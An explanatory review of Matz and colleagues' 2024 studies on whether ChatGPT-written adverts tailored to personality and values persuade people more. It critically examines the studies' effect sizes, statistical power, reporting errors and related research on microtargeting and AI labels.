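# Matz and colleagues' 2024 studies of personalized persuasion with ChatGPT

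## What is personalized persuasion, and what did Matz and colleagues set out to test?

Personalized persuasion means tailoring a persuasive message to the person who will read it. For example, a phone company might advertise the same handset to sociable people by showing a party and to shy people by showing a quiet evening. A campaigner might defend a climate policy by appealing to patriotism in one leaflet and to justice in another. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (*Scientific Reports*, February 2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues reported that ChatGPT could write such messages from a single short instruction, and that these messages were more influential than non-personalized ones. The paper covers seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants from Prolific, an online panel. That total counts 297 people twice, because everyone in the final study had already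 taken part in an earlier one.

Personalized persuasion was already a worry before ChatGPT. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had boasted of swaying voters by exploiting psychological weaknesses inferred from their online data. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, think the company most likely exaggerated, but they also explain why large language models (LLMs) revived the concern. LLMs, the programs behind ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text and write text in reply to a prompt. Producing a separate advert for every kind of voter used to take time and careful checking, and now an LLM might do it. Matz and colleagues posted a first version of their paper in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT's release.

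### Profiling and writing

Matz and colleagues divide personalized persuasion into two steps: finding out what the recipient is like, and writing a message that suits that kind of person. By 2023, software could do much of the profiling. Researchers had estimated people's personalities from Facebook Likes, the language of posts, profile pictures, card spending and phone sensor data. Simchon and colleagues cite a finding that a program given 300 of a person's Likes could judge their personality more accurately than their spouse could.

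People still had to write the messages, and every extra version required more writers. A later paper, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, identifies the same two burdens as the basic constraint on microtargeting, which uses data about individuals or small groups to aim personalized persuasion at them. If an LLM could write the messages, the whole process from data to advert could run without a human author.

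The 2024 studies test only that second step. Participants filled in personality and values questionnaires, so the researchers had about as good a profile of each person as one can get. An advertiser who guesses at traits from browsing data would have a worse profile, and the same messages would presumably be less persuasive.

### The traits, motives and values

The Big Five is the standard model of personality. It scores each person on Openness (a taste for novelty over convention), Conscientiousness (order and self-discipline), Extraversion (seeking company and excitement), Agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and Neuroticism (proneness to worry and low moods). Each trait is a scale rather than a type, and most people score near the middle.

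A beauty retailer's 2017 campaign matched adverts to people's level of Extraversion. The advert for extraverts showed a woman dancing, with the line "Dance like no one's watching (but they totally are)", according to the Ad Council's *Ads targeted based on personality traits*. The one for introverts showed a woman enjoying time alone, with the line "Beauty doesn't have to shout", according to Entrepreneur's *Your Facebook Likes Can Tell Advertisers If You’re an Introvert or Extrovert*. Adverts can be matched to other traits too. For a trip to Rome, an open person might get an advert about art and ancient history, and a person low in Conscientiousness might get one about sleeping in and ignoring the itinerary. An agreeable person might get a phone advert about staying close to friends. Matz and colleagues wrote nothing for Neuroticism, because a calm, reassuring message would appeal to people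 whether or not they are anxious.

Regulatory focus is a difference in what motivates people. People with a promotion focus respond more to the prospect of good outcomes, while people with a prevention focus respond more to the prospect of avoiding bad ones. Someone recommending exercise might therefore tell the first group that "exercise leads to good health" and the second that "exercise prevents illness."

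Moral foundations are concerns on which people base moral judgements: Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Purity. Liberals tend to base their judgements on Care and Fairness, conservatives more on the other three. ChatGPT's climate speech for Loyalty appealed to protecting one's community and country, while its Fairness speech focused on poor communities that suffer most from a warming climate. The two speeches share a structure and a nearly identical paragraph about leading by example, but each uses the vocabulary of its own value. In some of their analyses, Matz and colleagues used political ideology instead of moral foundations, since a campaign can buy or infer someone's politics far more easily than their score on a moral questionnaire.

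### What a matching effect measures

Most of the results in the paper are matching effects. A matching effect exists when people who score higher on a trait respond better to the message written for that trait. Matz and colleagues express its size as a standardized coefficient, β.

Suppose 200 people rate an advert written for extraverts, and their ratings have a standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the average) of 2 points. A β of 0.25 means that people one standard deviation higher in extraversion rate the advert 0.25 × 2, or half a point, higher on average. The 95% confidence interval, which is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, might run from 0.11 to 0.39, or about 0.2 to 0.8 points. If the interval included zero, for example by running from −0.05 to 0.55, researchers would call the result not statistically significant. When a study compares two groups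 who saw different adverts, β is the difference between the groups, again in standard deviations.

The slope in the example could arise because extraverts like the party advert or because introverts dislike it. A matching effect therefore doesn't show the personalization gain, which is how much more a matched message persuades than a generic one written for anybody. Advertisers want to know this gain, but only the last of the seven sub-studies included the generic adverts needed to measure it.

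### What earlier experiments had found

The best-known evidence before ChatGPT came from Facebook. *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) reported three advertising campaigns there that reached about 3.7 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers selected them by their Likes. A database that paired millions of users' Likes with personality scores showed, for instance, that people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted and people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted. The researchers showed both audiences adverts designed for introverts and adverts designed for extraverts.

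In the beauty campaign, which went only to women, those who saw a matched advert were 1.54 times as likely to make a purchase as those who saw a mismatched one, but matching made no difference to clicks. There were only 390 purchases among 3.1 million women, or about 15 per 100,000 with a matched advert and 10 per 100,000 with a mismatched one. The headline figure of "50% more purchases" is therefore also a rise from about 0.010% to 0.015%, or 0.005 percentage points. Both figures are correct, and a retailer with millions of viewers may reasonably care about the larger one.

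In the second campaign, for a crossword app, matching adverts to people's Openness raised both clicks and installations, though the gain in installations came almost entirely from people low in Openness. The third campaign, for a puzzle game, compared a tailored advert with the company's standard one among a mostly introverted audience. The tailored advert led 0.37% of the people reached to install the game, compared with 0.32% for the standard advert. Because the campaign had only one audience, the soothing new advert could simply have been better than the company's "Ready? FIRE!", although the researchers report additional evidence that this doesn't fully explain the result.

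The problem with these experiments is that Facebook's software is designed to show each advert to the users most likely to respond to it. Within the introverted audience, the women who saw one advert may therefore have differed from the women who saw the other in age, shopping habits or anything else the software can detect. Dean Eckles and colleagues published this objection in 2018. In *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*, Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) apply it to marketing research generally, arguing that studies that rely on the platforms' own tools for comparing adverts lack true random assignment.

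The 2017 figures give some reason to take the objection seriously. Among people low in Openness, the matched crossword advert reached 18,210 and the mismatched one 8,926, whereas random assignment would have split them about evenly. The gain in installations came from this same audience. The imbalance does not show that the gain was false (spending on the two adverts also differed), but it makes it hard to attribute the gain to the wording alone.

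*Appealing to Motivation to Change Attitudes, Intentions, and Behavior*, a meta-analysis by Joyal-Desmarais, Scharmer and colleagues (2022), provides broader support. It pools the results of 702 experiments with 206,482 participants, all from before 2019 and so before ChatGPT. Matching a message to people's motives, values or personality improved persuasion by an average of r = 0.20 (confidence interval 0.18 to 0.22). The r is a correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and 0.20 corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between two groups.

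Simchon and colleagues give the figure as 0.17, which is the meta-analysis's estimate for messages tailored to the person, the relevant kind here. The overall average also includes messages fitted to a situation or a product, and these did somewhat better, at 0.22.

The estimate also depends on what the matched message is compared with. It was 0.30 against messages that conflict with the reader's motives and 0.17 against generic ones. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues treat such contrasts as preliminary because they compare different studies, but the direction is what one would expect if part of a typical matching effect comes from the harm done by mismatched messages. Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) tested this directly with American adults in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance*. In the political case, the harm from mismatched messages was larger than the benefit from matched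 ones.

The meta-analysis is a limited guide to the ChatGPT results for two reasons. First, the effects vary widely. For most outcomes, the range in which a new experiment's result should fall runs from −0.20 or lower to above 0.50, so even a well-made matched message can have no effect or backfire. Second, the pooled attitude measures concern the product, policy or behaviour that a message promotes. Joyal-Desmarais and colleagues deliberately excluded people's opinions of the message itself, while the 2024 studies rely heavily on such opinions, measuring whether a reader finds an advert persuasive.

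### What the models were told, and why it might work

Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT very short prompts, with no information about a person's age, job, purchase history or writing. For the introverts' phone advert, the whole prompt was "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is reserved and quiet." They took the adjectives from a ten-item personality questionnaire and softened a few, describing a person low in Agreeableness as "competitive" instead of "quarrelsome". For exercise and climate action, they named the characteristic itself, asking for an advert for "a prevention-focused person" or one tailored to people who score high on Fairness. A separate pre-test provided evidence that the messages fit the characteristics they were written for.

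The final study used both styles of prompt, a trait label for adverts about a weekend in Rome and adjectives for adverts about Nike sneakers. The researchers told ChatGPT not to mention the traits, but it sometimes did. One Rome advert for extraverts ends with an invitation to experience "the extraverted side of life".

Matz and colleagues had wanted to give ChatGPT a person's whole personality profile. When they tried, it wrote separate sentences for Openness, Extraversion and Conscientiousness and didn't combine them into an advert for one person, so they went back to using a single trait per message.

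Study 1 used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 from late 2022, and the later messages came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the 2023 model behind the free version of ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 while the research was under way. Matz and colleagues argue that their results probably understate what LLMs can do, because they used minimal prompts and early models. That is plausible for the quality of the writing, but better writing does not help much if readers care little about the trait a message targets.

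Matz and colleagues hypothesized that people would prefer messages written for their own characteristics, and they gave several reasons to expect that an LLM could write them. LLMs respond to many psychological tasks much as people do, and some researchers had suggested that the models could represent what others think and want, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. LLMs have also learned from a far wider range of human expression than any one copywriter could read. And people who write persuasive messages tend to use the arguments that would persuade themselves, a bias that Matz and colleagues said algorithms do not have.

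That last reason is the weakest, because Matz and colleagues cite research showing the bias in humans but none showing that LLMs lack it, even though LLMs learned to write from humans with that bias. A comparison with human copywriters would have helped settle the point, but none of the seven sub-studies includes one.

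## Did people prefer the messages written for their own traits and values?

In Studies 1a to 3c, Matz and colleagues compared tailored messages only with one another, so the results measure the effect of matching a message to the person, not the benefit of a tailored message over a generic one. The matching effect was fairly consistent for Openness, Extraversion and political ideology, absent for Agreeableness, and mixed for everything else. The table gives each effect as β, with an asterisk where the confidence interval excludes zero.

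| Study (participants) | Product or cause | Measure | Trait and matching effect (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (120) | iPhone | Two-ended scale | Openness 0.36\*, Conscientiousness 0.29\*, Extraversion 0.40\*, Agreeableness −0.17 |
| 1b (471) | iPhone | Two-ended scale | Openness 0.16\*, Conscientiousness 0.20\*, Extraversion 0.29\*, Agreeableness 0.00 |
| 2 (192) | Nike sneakers | Two-ended scale | Openness 0.19\*, Conscientiousness 0.08, Extraversion 0.19\*, Agreeableness 0.00 |
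| 2 | Exercise | Two-ended scale | Regulatory focus 0.12 |
| 2 | Climate action | Dividing 100 points | Loyalty 0.17\*, Fairness 0.25\*, Authority 0.22\*, Purity −0.04, Care 0.06 (printed as −0.06), political ideology 0.22\* |
| 3a (192) | iPhone | Rating | Openness 0.24\*, Extraversion 0.35\* |
| 3a | iPhone | Willingness to pay | Openness 0.15, Extraversion 0.26\* |
| 3b (196) | Climate action | Rating | Political ideology 0.18\* |
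| 3b | Climate action | Willingness to donate | Political ideology 0.24\* |
| 3c (320) | iPhone | Rating; willingness to pay | Extraversion 0.25\*; 0.04 |
| 3c | Climate action | Rating; willingness to donate | Political ideology 0.23\*; 0.08 |

### Two adverts side by side

In Study 1a, 120 people read pairs of iPhone adverts written by GPT-3. One advert in each pair was for people high in a trait, such as extraversion, and the other was for people low in it. Participants rated which advert they found more persuasive, and by how much, on an 11-point scale with one advert at each end. The middle of the scale meant they saw no difference.

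The two-ended scale avoids a common problem in persuasion surveys. If researchers ask how much an advert changed someone's opinion, an iPhone fan may give a high number because they already like iPhones. When both adverts are for the same phone, that liking can't favour either one. The drawback is that people rarely read two versions of an advert side by side, and doing so draws attention to the difference under study.

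In Study 1a, people higher in Openness, Conscientiousness and Extraversion leaned more towards the adverts written for those traits. Study 1b found the same pattern with 471 people, but the effects were smaller, falling from 0.36 to 0.16 for Openness and from 0.40 to 0.29 for Extraversion. Study 1b is the better guide because its larger sample makes the estimates much more precise. Its interval for Extraversion runs from 0.18 to 0.39, compared with 0.16 to 0.63 in Study 1a.

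An effect of 0.29 is noticeable, but the preferences of more and less extraverted people still overlap a lot. If we treat it as a simple correlation and assume bell-shaped scores, about 59% of people with above-average Extraversion would lean towards the extraverts' advert more than the typical participant does, compared with 41% of people below average. Without any matching effect, both figures would be 50%.

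### Does it matter if people know?

Study 1b also tested whether disclosing the use of GPT-3 changed the matching effects. One group learned nothing about where the adverts came from, a second learned that GPT-3 had written them, and a third also learned that GPT-3 had tailored them to different personalities. The effects did not differ significantly between groups. Matz and colleagues call this initial evidence that AI labels may do little to reduce a message's influence, and they ask others to replicate it.

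It is weak evidence because each group had only about 157 people, which makes the margin of error on the difference between two matching effects roughly ±0.2. If disclosure cut the Extraversion effect in half, from 0.29 to about 0.15, a study of this size would detect the change about one time in four, by a rough calculation. It would have a good chance of detecting a change (around three in four) only if disclosure eliminated the effect.

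The two-ended scale also can't measure whether disclosure makes the adverts less persuasive overall, only whether it changes which advert people prefer. GPT-3 wrote both adverts in every pair, so a reader who learned this and trusted both of them less might still have marked the same point on the scale.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) did measure overall persuasion in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes, before and after reading a message in its favour by GPT-4o. Support rose by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Compared with no label, a label naming an expert AI model as the author changed this increase by 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label could have weakened the messages slightly, but probably not by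 more than about a fifth. But these messages were not personalized.

The best comparison for warnings about tailoring itself is *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025). In a pilot, the researchers split 565 people into two groups and showed warnings to only one. They found no significant effect, but the pilot had only a 25% chance of detecting the small reduction they cared about. They therefore ran three more studies, with 666, 432 and 669 people, in which everyone saw tailored adverts both with and without a warning. These studies had at least a 94% chance of detecting a 5% drop in rated persuasiveness. The warnings made no meaningful difference, and people still rated tailored adverts as more persuasive than untailored ones. The adverts were real political adverts from Facebook, chosen to suit people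 high or low in Openness, so the result may not apply exactly to text an LLM writes to order. Still, it makes the finding in Study 1b more believable.

### Sneakers, exercise and climate speeches

Study 2 tested other topics with 192 people. For Nike sneakers, Openness and Extraversion again predicted which advert people preferred, but Conscientiousness no longer did.

For the exercise adverts, Matz and colleagues subtracted each person's prevention score from their promotion score and tested whether people with a larger difference preferred the promotion advert more strongly. The effect of 0.12 (interval −0.03 to 0.27) was not significant, but the study was too small to rule out an effect as large as those for sneakers.

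The climate speeches needed a different measure because a moral foundation has no opposite to put at the other end of a scale. Participants imagined five politicians, each giving a different speech for climate action, and divided 100 points among the speeches according to how persuasive they found each one. People who scored higher on Loyalty, Fairness or Authority gave more points to the speech written for that value. The more liberal participants were, the more points they gave to the Care and Fairness speeches combined.

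Purity and Care showed no significant matching effect. The paper prints the coefficient for Care as −0.06, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.21. The minus sign is probably a misprint, because a coefficient should be in the middle of its interval, which is about +0.06. The paper's count of effects in the expected direction is also correct only if Care is positive. The paper also seems to misreport how consistently people answered the personality questionnaire, since the figures for all five traits are identical in Studies 1a and 2 although the samples differ. Neither error changes which results are significant.

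The climate test's results for individual moral foundations are hard to interpret for two reasons. The points must add up to 100, so one speech can gain points only if another loses them. People's scores on the foundations are also correlated, at 0.34 on average and up to 0.75, which is why Matz and colleagues analysed each foundation separately. The apparent effect of Authority might therefore partly reflect another value that the same people hold.

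Study 2 also included eleven tests, enough that one could easily come out significant by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no effect) below about 0.0045. Only Fairness (0.001) and political ideology (0.003) meet that standard, while Authority (0.005) just misses it. The Openness and Extraversion results for sneakers also miss it, but they are easier to believe because Studies 1a and 1b had already found matching effects for the same traits.

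### One message at a time

In Studies 3a and 3b, participants rated each message separately, much as they might come across adverts in a newsfeed. They also said how much they would pay for the phone, up to $1,000, or donate to the politician, up to $100.

Study 3a used only the four iPhone adverts written for the high end of a trait. People rated each advert separately, so their answers also depended on whether they rate everything highly and how much money they have to spend, a problem the two-ended scale had avoided. Matz and colleagues therefore predicted each person's answer for one advert from their answers for the other three, and analysed only the difference between the actual and predicted answers. For example, people who would pay $600 after each of the other adverts might typically offer $610 after the extraverts' advert. If one of them offered $650, the difference would be $40.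 This removes most of the effect of a general liking for iPhones or a habit of giving high numbers. The analysis also adjusted for each person's average answer and for the order of the adverts.

People who scored one standard deviation higher on Extraversion tended to be willing to pay $33 more for the iPhone after reading the advert written for extraverts. This figure is relative to what the same person would pay after reading the other tailored adverts, not a standard one. The equivalent figure for Openness was $19, which was not significant. The study did not test matching for Conscientiousness or Agreeableness, because only Openness and Extraversion had given robust results earlier.

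Study 3b used the five climate speeches. Liberals tend to like any appeal for climate action, so Matz and colleagues took each person's average for the Care and Fairness speeches and subtracted their average for the Purity, Loyalty and Authority speeches. For each standard deviation more liberal a person was, this difference moved about $2, out of a possible $100, in favour of the politician using liberal appeals. Most of the effect came from the Fairness and Loyalty speeches. The β of 0.24 for this effect is among the larger ones for political messages in these studies, but $2 is not much for a campaign to gain from one person.

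### One version per person

Seeing several versions could still have influenced the answers in Studies 3a and 3b. Someone who has just priced a phone after one advert may feel they should give a different price after another. In Study 3c, each of the 320 participants therefore saw only one iPhone advert, written for either extraverts or introverts, and one climate speech, based on either Fairness or Loyalty. Matz and colleagues preregistered this study, meaning they recorded their plan in advance.

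Here β measures how much a trait's effect differs between people who saw one version and people who saw the other. For ratings, β was 0.25 for the phone (interval 0.03 to 0.47) and 0.23 for the speeches (0.02 to 0.43). The matching effect therefore appeared even when each person saw only one version.

Matching had no significant effect on willingness to pay (0.04 for the phone and 0.08 for the donation). Extraverts offered more for the iPhone whichever advert they saw, and liberals donated more whichever speech they read. Matz and colleagues suggest that detecting small effects on spending may take larger samples or repeated exposure. That is possible, since the interval for the phone runs from −0.19 to 0.27 and so includes an effect as large as the one on ratings. Comparing spending between people is also much noisier than comparing one person's answers, because budgets vary so much. But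 the spending effects in Studies 3a and 3b might equally have arisen because participants saw several versions and adjusted their prices to fit. The results of Study 3c are consistent with both explanations.

The researchers had planned to split participants at the median into high and low groups on both Extraversion and ideology. Ideology scores clustered towards the liberal end, so any split would have been arbitrary or very uneven, and they used the full range of scores instead. The preregistration had listed that analysis as an additional check, and the Extraversion results were the same with either method. This one departure from the plan is therefore a small concern, although the result for political speeches does not come from the planned main analysis.

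### Why traits and subjects differed

Matz and colleagues suggest that messages matched to Openness and Extraversion worked best because these traits are the easiest to observe, so LLMs may have been trained on more text about them. Algorithms also predict these two traits from Facebook posts more accurately than Conscientiousness or Agreeableness. However, the pre-test indicated that the messages suited the intended personalities, so a model's failure to express a trait probably doesn't fully explain the differences between traits.

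For Agreeableness, Matz and colleagues propose that agreeable people respond well to any kind of persuasion. That could explain why agreeable readers had no preference between two adverts, but not why less agreeable readers didn't prefer the one written for them. Their other suggestion is more convincing. Agreeableness involves altruism and social harmony, and none of the messages mentioned either.

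Another possible cause is that one version of a message makes a better case than the other, as Xu, Zhou and Zhao (2026) found in *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion*. They gave GPT-4 similar trait descriptions and used the same 11-point scale with Chinese participants, most of them young and university-educated. In their first experiment, with 189 people, they tailored messages about smartwatches and flu vaccines to Openness and Conscientiousness. Only the vaccine messages tailored to Conscientiousness showed a matching effect, although experts could identify the intended trait in every message. The smartwatch advert for open people called the watch "a timepiece of art" and said little about its functions, while the version for traditional people made a better case for buying it by covering health data, calls and payments.

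Xu and colleagues then told GPT-4 to mention the same core features in both versions. The matching effect appeared in nearly all the comparisons with 219 new participants, and in 16 of 18 with another 210 people and five other topics. Something besides the fixed content may have contributed to the improvement, because the researchers used separate samples instead of randomly assigning people to fixed or free content. Even so, differences in content could help explain why Conscientiousness mattered for phones but not for sneakers.

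Three of the 18 comparisons tested appeals for disaster donations tailored to Agreeableness. Only two of the 18 failed to show a matching effect, so at least one of these three showed it. Agreeableness can evidently matter when the subject is helping others, which fits the point about altruism.

A matching effect can occur even when some people prefer a message written for others. In the same experiments, participants as a whole strongly preferred the extraverts' advert for a music festival, by 0.65 to 0.74 standard deviations, presumably because people expect festivals to be lively. Introverts can share that preference but hold it less strongly than extraverts do. A festival organiser with an introverted audience might then sell more tickets with the extraverts' advert.

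## How much better was a tailored ad than a generic one?

A matching effect can be large even when tailoring gains an advertiser nothing. Suppose extraverts rate a phone advert written for extraverts 5.5 out of 7 and one written for introverts 4.5, and introverts do the reverse. The matching effect is then one point. But if everyone also rates a generic advert 5.5, the personalization gain is zero, because the company would do just as well showing everyone the generic advert. The matching effect would still be one point if the generic advert scored 5.0 or 6.0, but tailoring would gain half a point in the first case and lose half a point in the second.

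Studies 1 to 3 are compatible with all of these cases. Matz and colleagues nevertheless summarize the whole paper as showing that personalized messages influence people more than non-personalized ones. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion*, from Teeny's business school, describes the common theme of research in this field as personalized messages working better than generic ones. Only Study 4 of the 2024 paper tests that claim.

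### How Study 4 worked

Six to nine months after Studies 3a to 3c, the researchers invited earlier participants back, and 297 gave usable answers. The researchers already had their personality scores, so ChatGPT could write adverts for each person.

The researchers converted each person's scores for Openness, Conscientiousness and Extraversion into percentiles, leaving out Agreeableness because it had shown no matching effect. They then chose the trait on which the person was furthest from the 50th percentile. Someone at the 40th percentile for Openness, the 70th for Extraversion and the 15th for Conscientiousness is 10, 20 and 35 points away, so ChatGPT wrote for a person low in Conscientiousness. All but 10 of the 297 people were in roughly the top or bottom third on the trait chosen for them.

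Each participant got a newly written advert for a weekend in Rome and another for Nike sneakers. For comparison, ChatGPT wrote five generic adverts per product from prompts that included no information about the reader, such as "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome". Each participant saw one of the five at random.

Participants saw both the tailored and the generic advert for each product, in random order. They rated how persuasive each advert was and how much more interested it made them in the product, both on a seven-point scale, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. Participants also said how much they would spend, up to $2,000 on the trip and $150 on the sneakers.

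The researchers analysed these answers in two ways. The comparison between people uses only the first advert each person saw for a product, which was tailored for about half the participants and generic for the rest. The comparison within people uses both answers from each person.

### The gains for Rome and for sneakers

The table shows how much better the tailored adverts did, with an asterisk where the gain is statistically significant.

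| Product and measure | Gain between people (β) | Gain within people (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Rome, rating | 0.43 points (0.31\*) | 0.24 points (0.16\*) |
| Rome, willingness to pay | $117 (0.24\*) | $58 (0.19\*) |
| Sneakers, rating | 0.17 points (0.12) | 0.11 points (0.08) |
| Sneakers, willingness to pay | $5.28 (0.17) | $1.85 (0.10) |

The d in the last column is the average difference between a person's two answers, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. For the Rome ratings, the average difference was 0.24 points and the standard deviation was about 1.5, so d is 0.16. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of 0.16 means about 56% of people lean towards the tailored advert and 44% towards the generic one.

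The $58 gain was a rise of about 7%, from an average of $858 to $916. Its d is not on the same scale as a β, which depends on how much people differ from one another. Stated budgets for the trip varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about $500, so the gain is only about 0.11 on the β scale. That is less than half the 0.24 from the comparison between people.

The gain between people is about twice as large because tailoring appears to have made little difference to the adverts that people saw second. The within-people figure is roughly the average of the gains for the adverts people saw first and second. If that average is $58 and the first gain was $117, the second must have been close to zero. The same calculation for ratings gives a gain of only about 0.05 points for the adverts seen second.

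One possible explanation is that, by chance, the people who saw the tailored Rome advert first were bigger spenders, which would inflate the first comparison and shrink the second. The within-people figure cancels out such differences, so it would then be the better estimate. Another possibility is that people who had already named a price stayed close to it for the second advert. In that case the first comparison is more reliable, and $58 is too low. The published results don't show which explanation is right, so there is little reason to quote $117 on its own.

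### How large a gain could the study detect?

Researchers usually want a study to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With about 148 people per group, the comparison between people reaches that standard only for gains of about 0.33 standard deviations or more. It can detect a smaller gain, but usually only when chance pushes the estimate up, because an estimate has to be about 0.23 standard deviations or larger to be statistically significant. For the Rome trip, that threshold is roughly $110, so a result of $58 would not have been statistically significant.

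Significant estimates from small studies tend to be too large. Suppose the true gain in ratings of the Rome advert is 0.17 standard deviations, about what the within-people comparison implies. A study of this size would find a significant difference between groups about three times in ten, and the significant estimates would average about 0.30. The published estimate is 0.31, which is what one would expect if it were inflated, though this doesn't prove that it is.

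The within-person comparison is more sensitive, with about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.16. But if the true effect were d = 0.08, the estimate for the sneaker ratings, the comparison would miss it about 70% of the time. The sneaker results are therefore compatible with either no gain or a small one.

Tailoring produced a gain of 0.24 points for Rome and 0.11 for sneakers, but the difference is within the margin of error, so tailoring may not have worked better for Rome. Matz and colleagues offer two reasons why it might have. An advert for a trip can select from many activities to suit the reader, and people may care more about fit when a purchase is expensive. The two tests also differed in that everyone saw the Rome adverts first, and the prompts named the trait for Rome but described it with adjectives for sneakers.

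### A better fit or a better advert?

Study 4 had no mismatched adverts, so it can't show that the tailored Rome adverts did better because they fitted their readers. They may have just been more interesting. The advert for people low in Conscientiousness suggests sleeping in, getting lost in cobbled streets and trying the local language. The generic advert printed beside it covers the Colosseum, Vatican City and local trattorias, then ends in three hashtags. A well-organized reader might also prefer the tailored advert, because describing any reader in the prompt gives ChatGPT something specific to write about.

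The tailored adverts may also have been longer. Of the four Rome adverts the paper prints, the generic one has about 73 words and the tailored ones have 94, 111 and 121. Four examples are too few to show that this was true of the full set, or that length affected anyone's answers.

Another weakness is that all the responses to generic adverts for a product depend on only five texts, each read by about 60 people. If those five happened to be dull, tailoring would look more effective than it is. The analysis treats the participants as a random sample but doesn't account for chance variation in the adverts ChatGPT generated.

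Showing some participants an advert written for somebody else's personality would have separated the effect of fit from the effect of writing quality. If the mismatched adverts had also beaten the generic ones, better writing would explain at least part of the gain. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier and Kleinberg, 2026) included falsely personalized donation appeals alongside generic and personalized ones. The matching effects in the earlier studies suggest that fit matters, at least for Openness and Extraversion, but they don't show how much it contributed here. Matz and colleagues describe Study 4 as only some evidence that matching helps, and they call for replication.

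### Thirty out of 33

Matz and colleagues report that, of the 33 effects they tested, 30 were in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant, although the p-values printed with the individual tests show 21 significant effects. If none of the effects were real, one would expect fewer than two significant results.

Only four of the 33 effects compare tailored adverts with generic ones, and two of them were significant, both for Rome. The other 29 are matching effects. The count is therefore good evidence that people's traits affect which messages they prefer, but it provides little evidence of how much better tailored adverts are than generic ones.

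The 33 results also overlap. Eleven come from the same 192 people in Study 2, and six involve the same iPhone advert for extraverts. If that text happened to express Extraversion unusually well, it would have strengthened all six results.

The paper supports the count with a t-value of 8.30, which it says shows that the proportion of significant effects is higher than chance. A t-value is an estimate divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. The 8.30 probably refers to the average of the 33 coefficients, about 0.18, instead of the proportion, because testing whether that average differs from zero gives the same value. Either way, the test treats the 33 results as independent and so overstates how certain they are.

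Matz and colleagues then extrapolate to the hundreds of adverts people see each day and call the potential influence unprecedented. But none of their studies measured what happens when someone sees tailored adverts repeatedly, or when competing companies all tailor theirs.

### Do ratings measure persuasion?

Someone can find an advert persuasive without being persuaded by it. Hackenburg and Margetts made this point in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), which answered criticism of their study. They had found no advantage from tailoring political messages to people's demographics, and they noted that their experiment measured attitude change directly, unlike the studies by Matz and colleagues and by Simchon and colleagues.

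Simchon and colleagues defend using persuasiveness ratings by citing a 2007 meta-analysis by Dillard, Weber and Vail, which found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions. That correlation is substantial, but a message could still be rated as persuasive and change few minds.

Critics also object that a correlation across people doesn't show which message works best, as Carrella and colleagues explain. For example, people who trust advertising might rate every advert highly and also want more of the products. Ratings and attitudes would then correlate even if the highest-rated advert persuaded no more people than the lowest-rated one.

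Carrella and colleagues answer with newer evidence from Ma and colleagues, who followed people over time in a randomized study. Anti-vaping adverts that people rated as more persuasive at the start led to lower susceptibility to vaping much later. This is better evidence because it links the ratings of particular messages to a later outcome. But the adverts weren't tailored, and a tailored advert could get a high rating just because readers recognize themselves in it.

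Matz and colleagues acknowledge that all their outcomes are self-reported. They argue that willingness to pay predicts real behaviour, and that they never asked people to predict how they would change. But for one of the two ratings, people had to judge whether the advert had made them more interested in the product, which is a similar kind of judgement. The spending question avoids that problem, though nobody had to pay the price they named.

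### Turning small effects into persuaded people

Simchon and colleagues had people rate political adverts in four studies, with 440 British participants in the first and about 800 in each of the others. They scored every person and every advert on Openness and measured the mismatch as the distance between the two scores, in standard deviations. In the first two studies, which used real Facebook adverts, each standard deviation of mismatch lowered the rating on a five-point scale by 0.07 points in the first and 0.08 in the second.

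In the other two studies, GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote existing adverts to appeal to people high or low in Openness. The researchers selected the ten pairs from each model whose two versions differed most. The effect was only −0.01 for GPT-3, which narrowly missed significance, and −0.03 for ChatGPT (interval −0.04 to −0.02). These effects may be smaller because rewriting mostly changes an advert's style, while the real adverts also differed in subject.

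Simchon and colleagues argue that such small effects can still matter in an election. They simulated 100,000 responses and counted anyone whose rating was above the scale's midpoint as persuaded. Moving from a typical mismatch to a perfect match added 2,490 persuaded people, and moving from the worst match to the best added 11,405.

The ChatGPT effect seems too small to produce the first figure, 2,490. A typical mismatch is about one standard deviation, so removing it would raise ratings by about 0.03 points. If ratings have a standard deviation of about one point, that increase would move at most about 1,200 people in 100,000 past the midpoint. The figure of 2,490 fits the real Facebook adverts better.

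The simulation also counts a person as persuaded if their rating rises from 2.99 to 3.01, which is much less than changing their vote. The studies had no generic adverts, so the extra 2,490 people come from a comparison with a typically mismatched advert. A campaign that sends everyone the same well-written message might gain fewer by switching to tailored adverts.

### Are the estimates conservative?

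Matz and colleagues think their results understate what AI can do. Besides the short prompts and early models, they cite their use of broad traits instead of finer aspects of personality, and of text without images. They also mention that the personality scores in Study 4 were months old. When participants repeated the questionnaire, their new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.88 on average, so correcting for the change would only raise a gain of 0.24 points to perhaps 0.27.

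Other features of the study probably made the gains larger than an advertiser could expect. Participants were paid to read the adverts, whereas most people scroll past adverts. The researchers also used a full questionnaire to choose each person's most extreme trait, and an advertiser would rarely have those answers.

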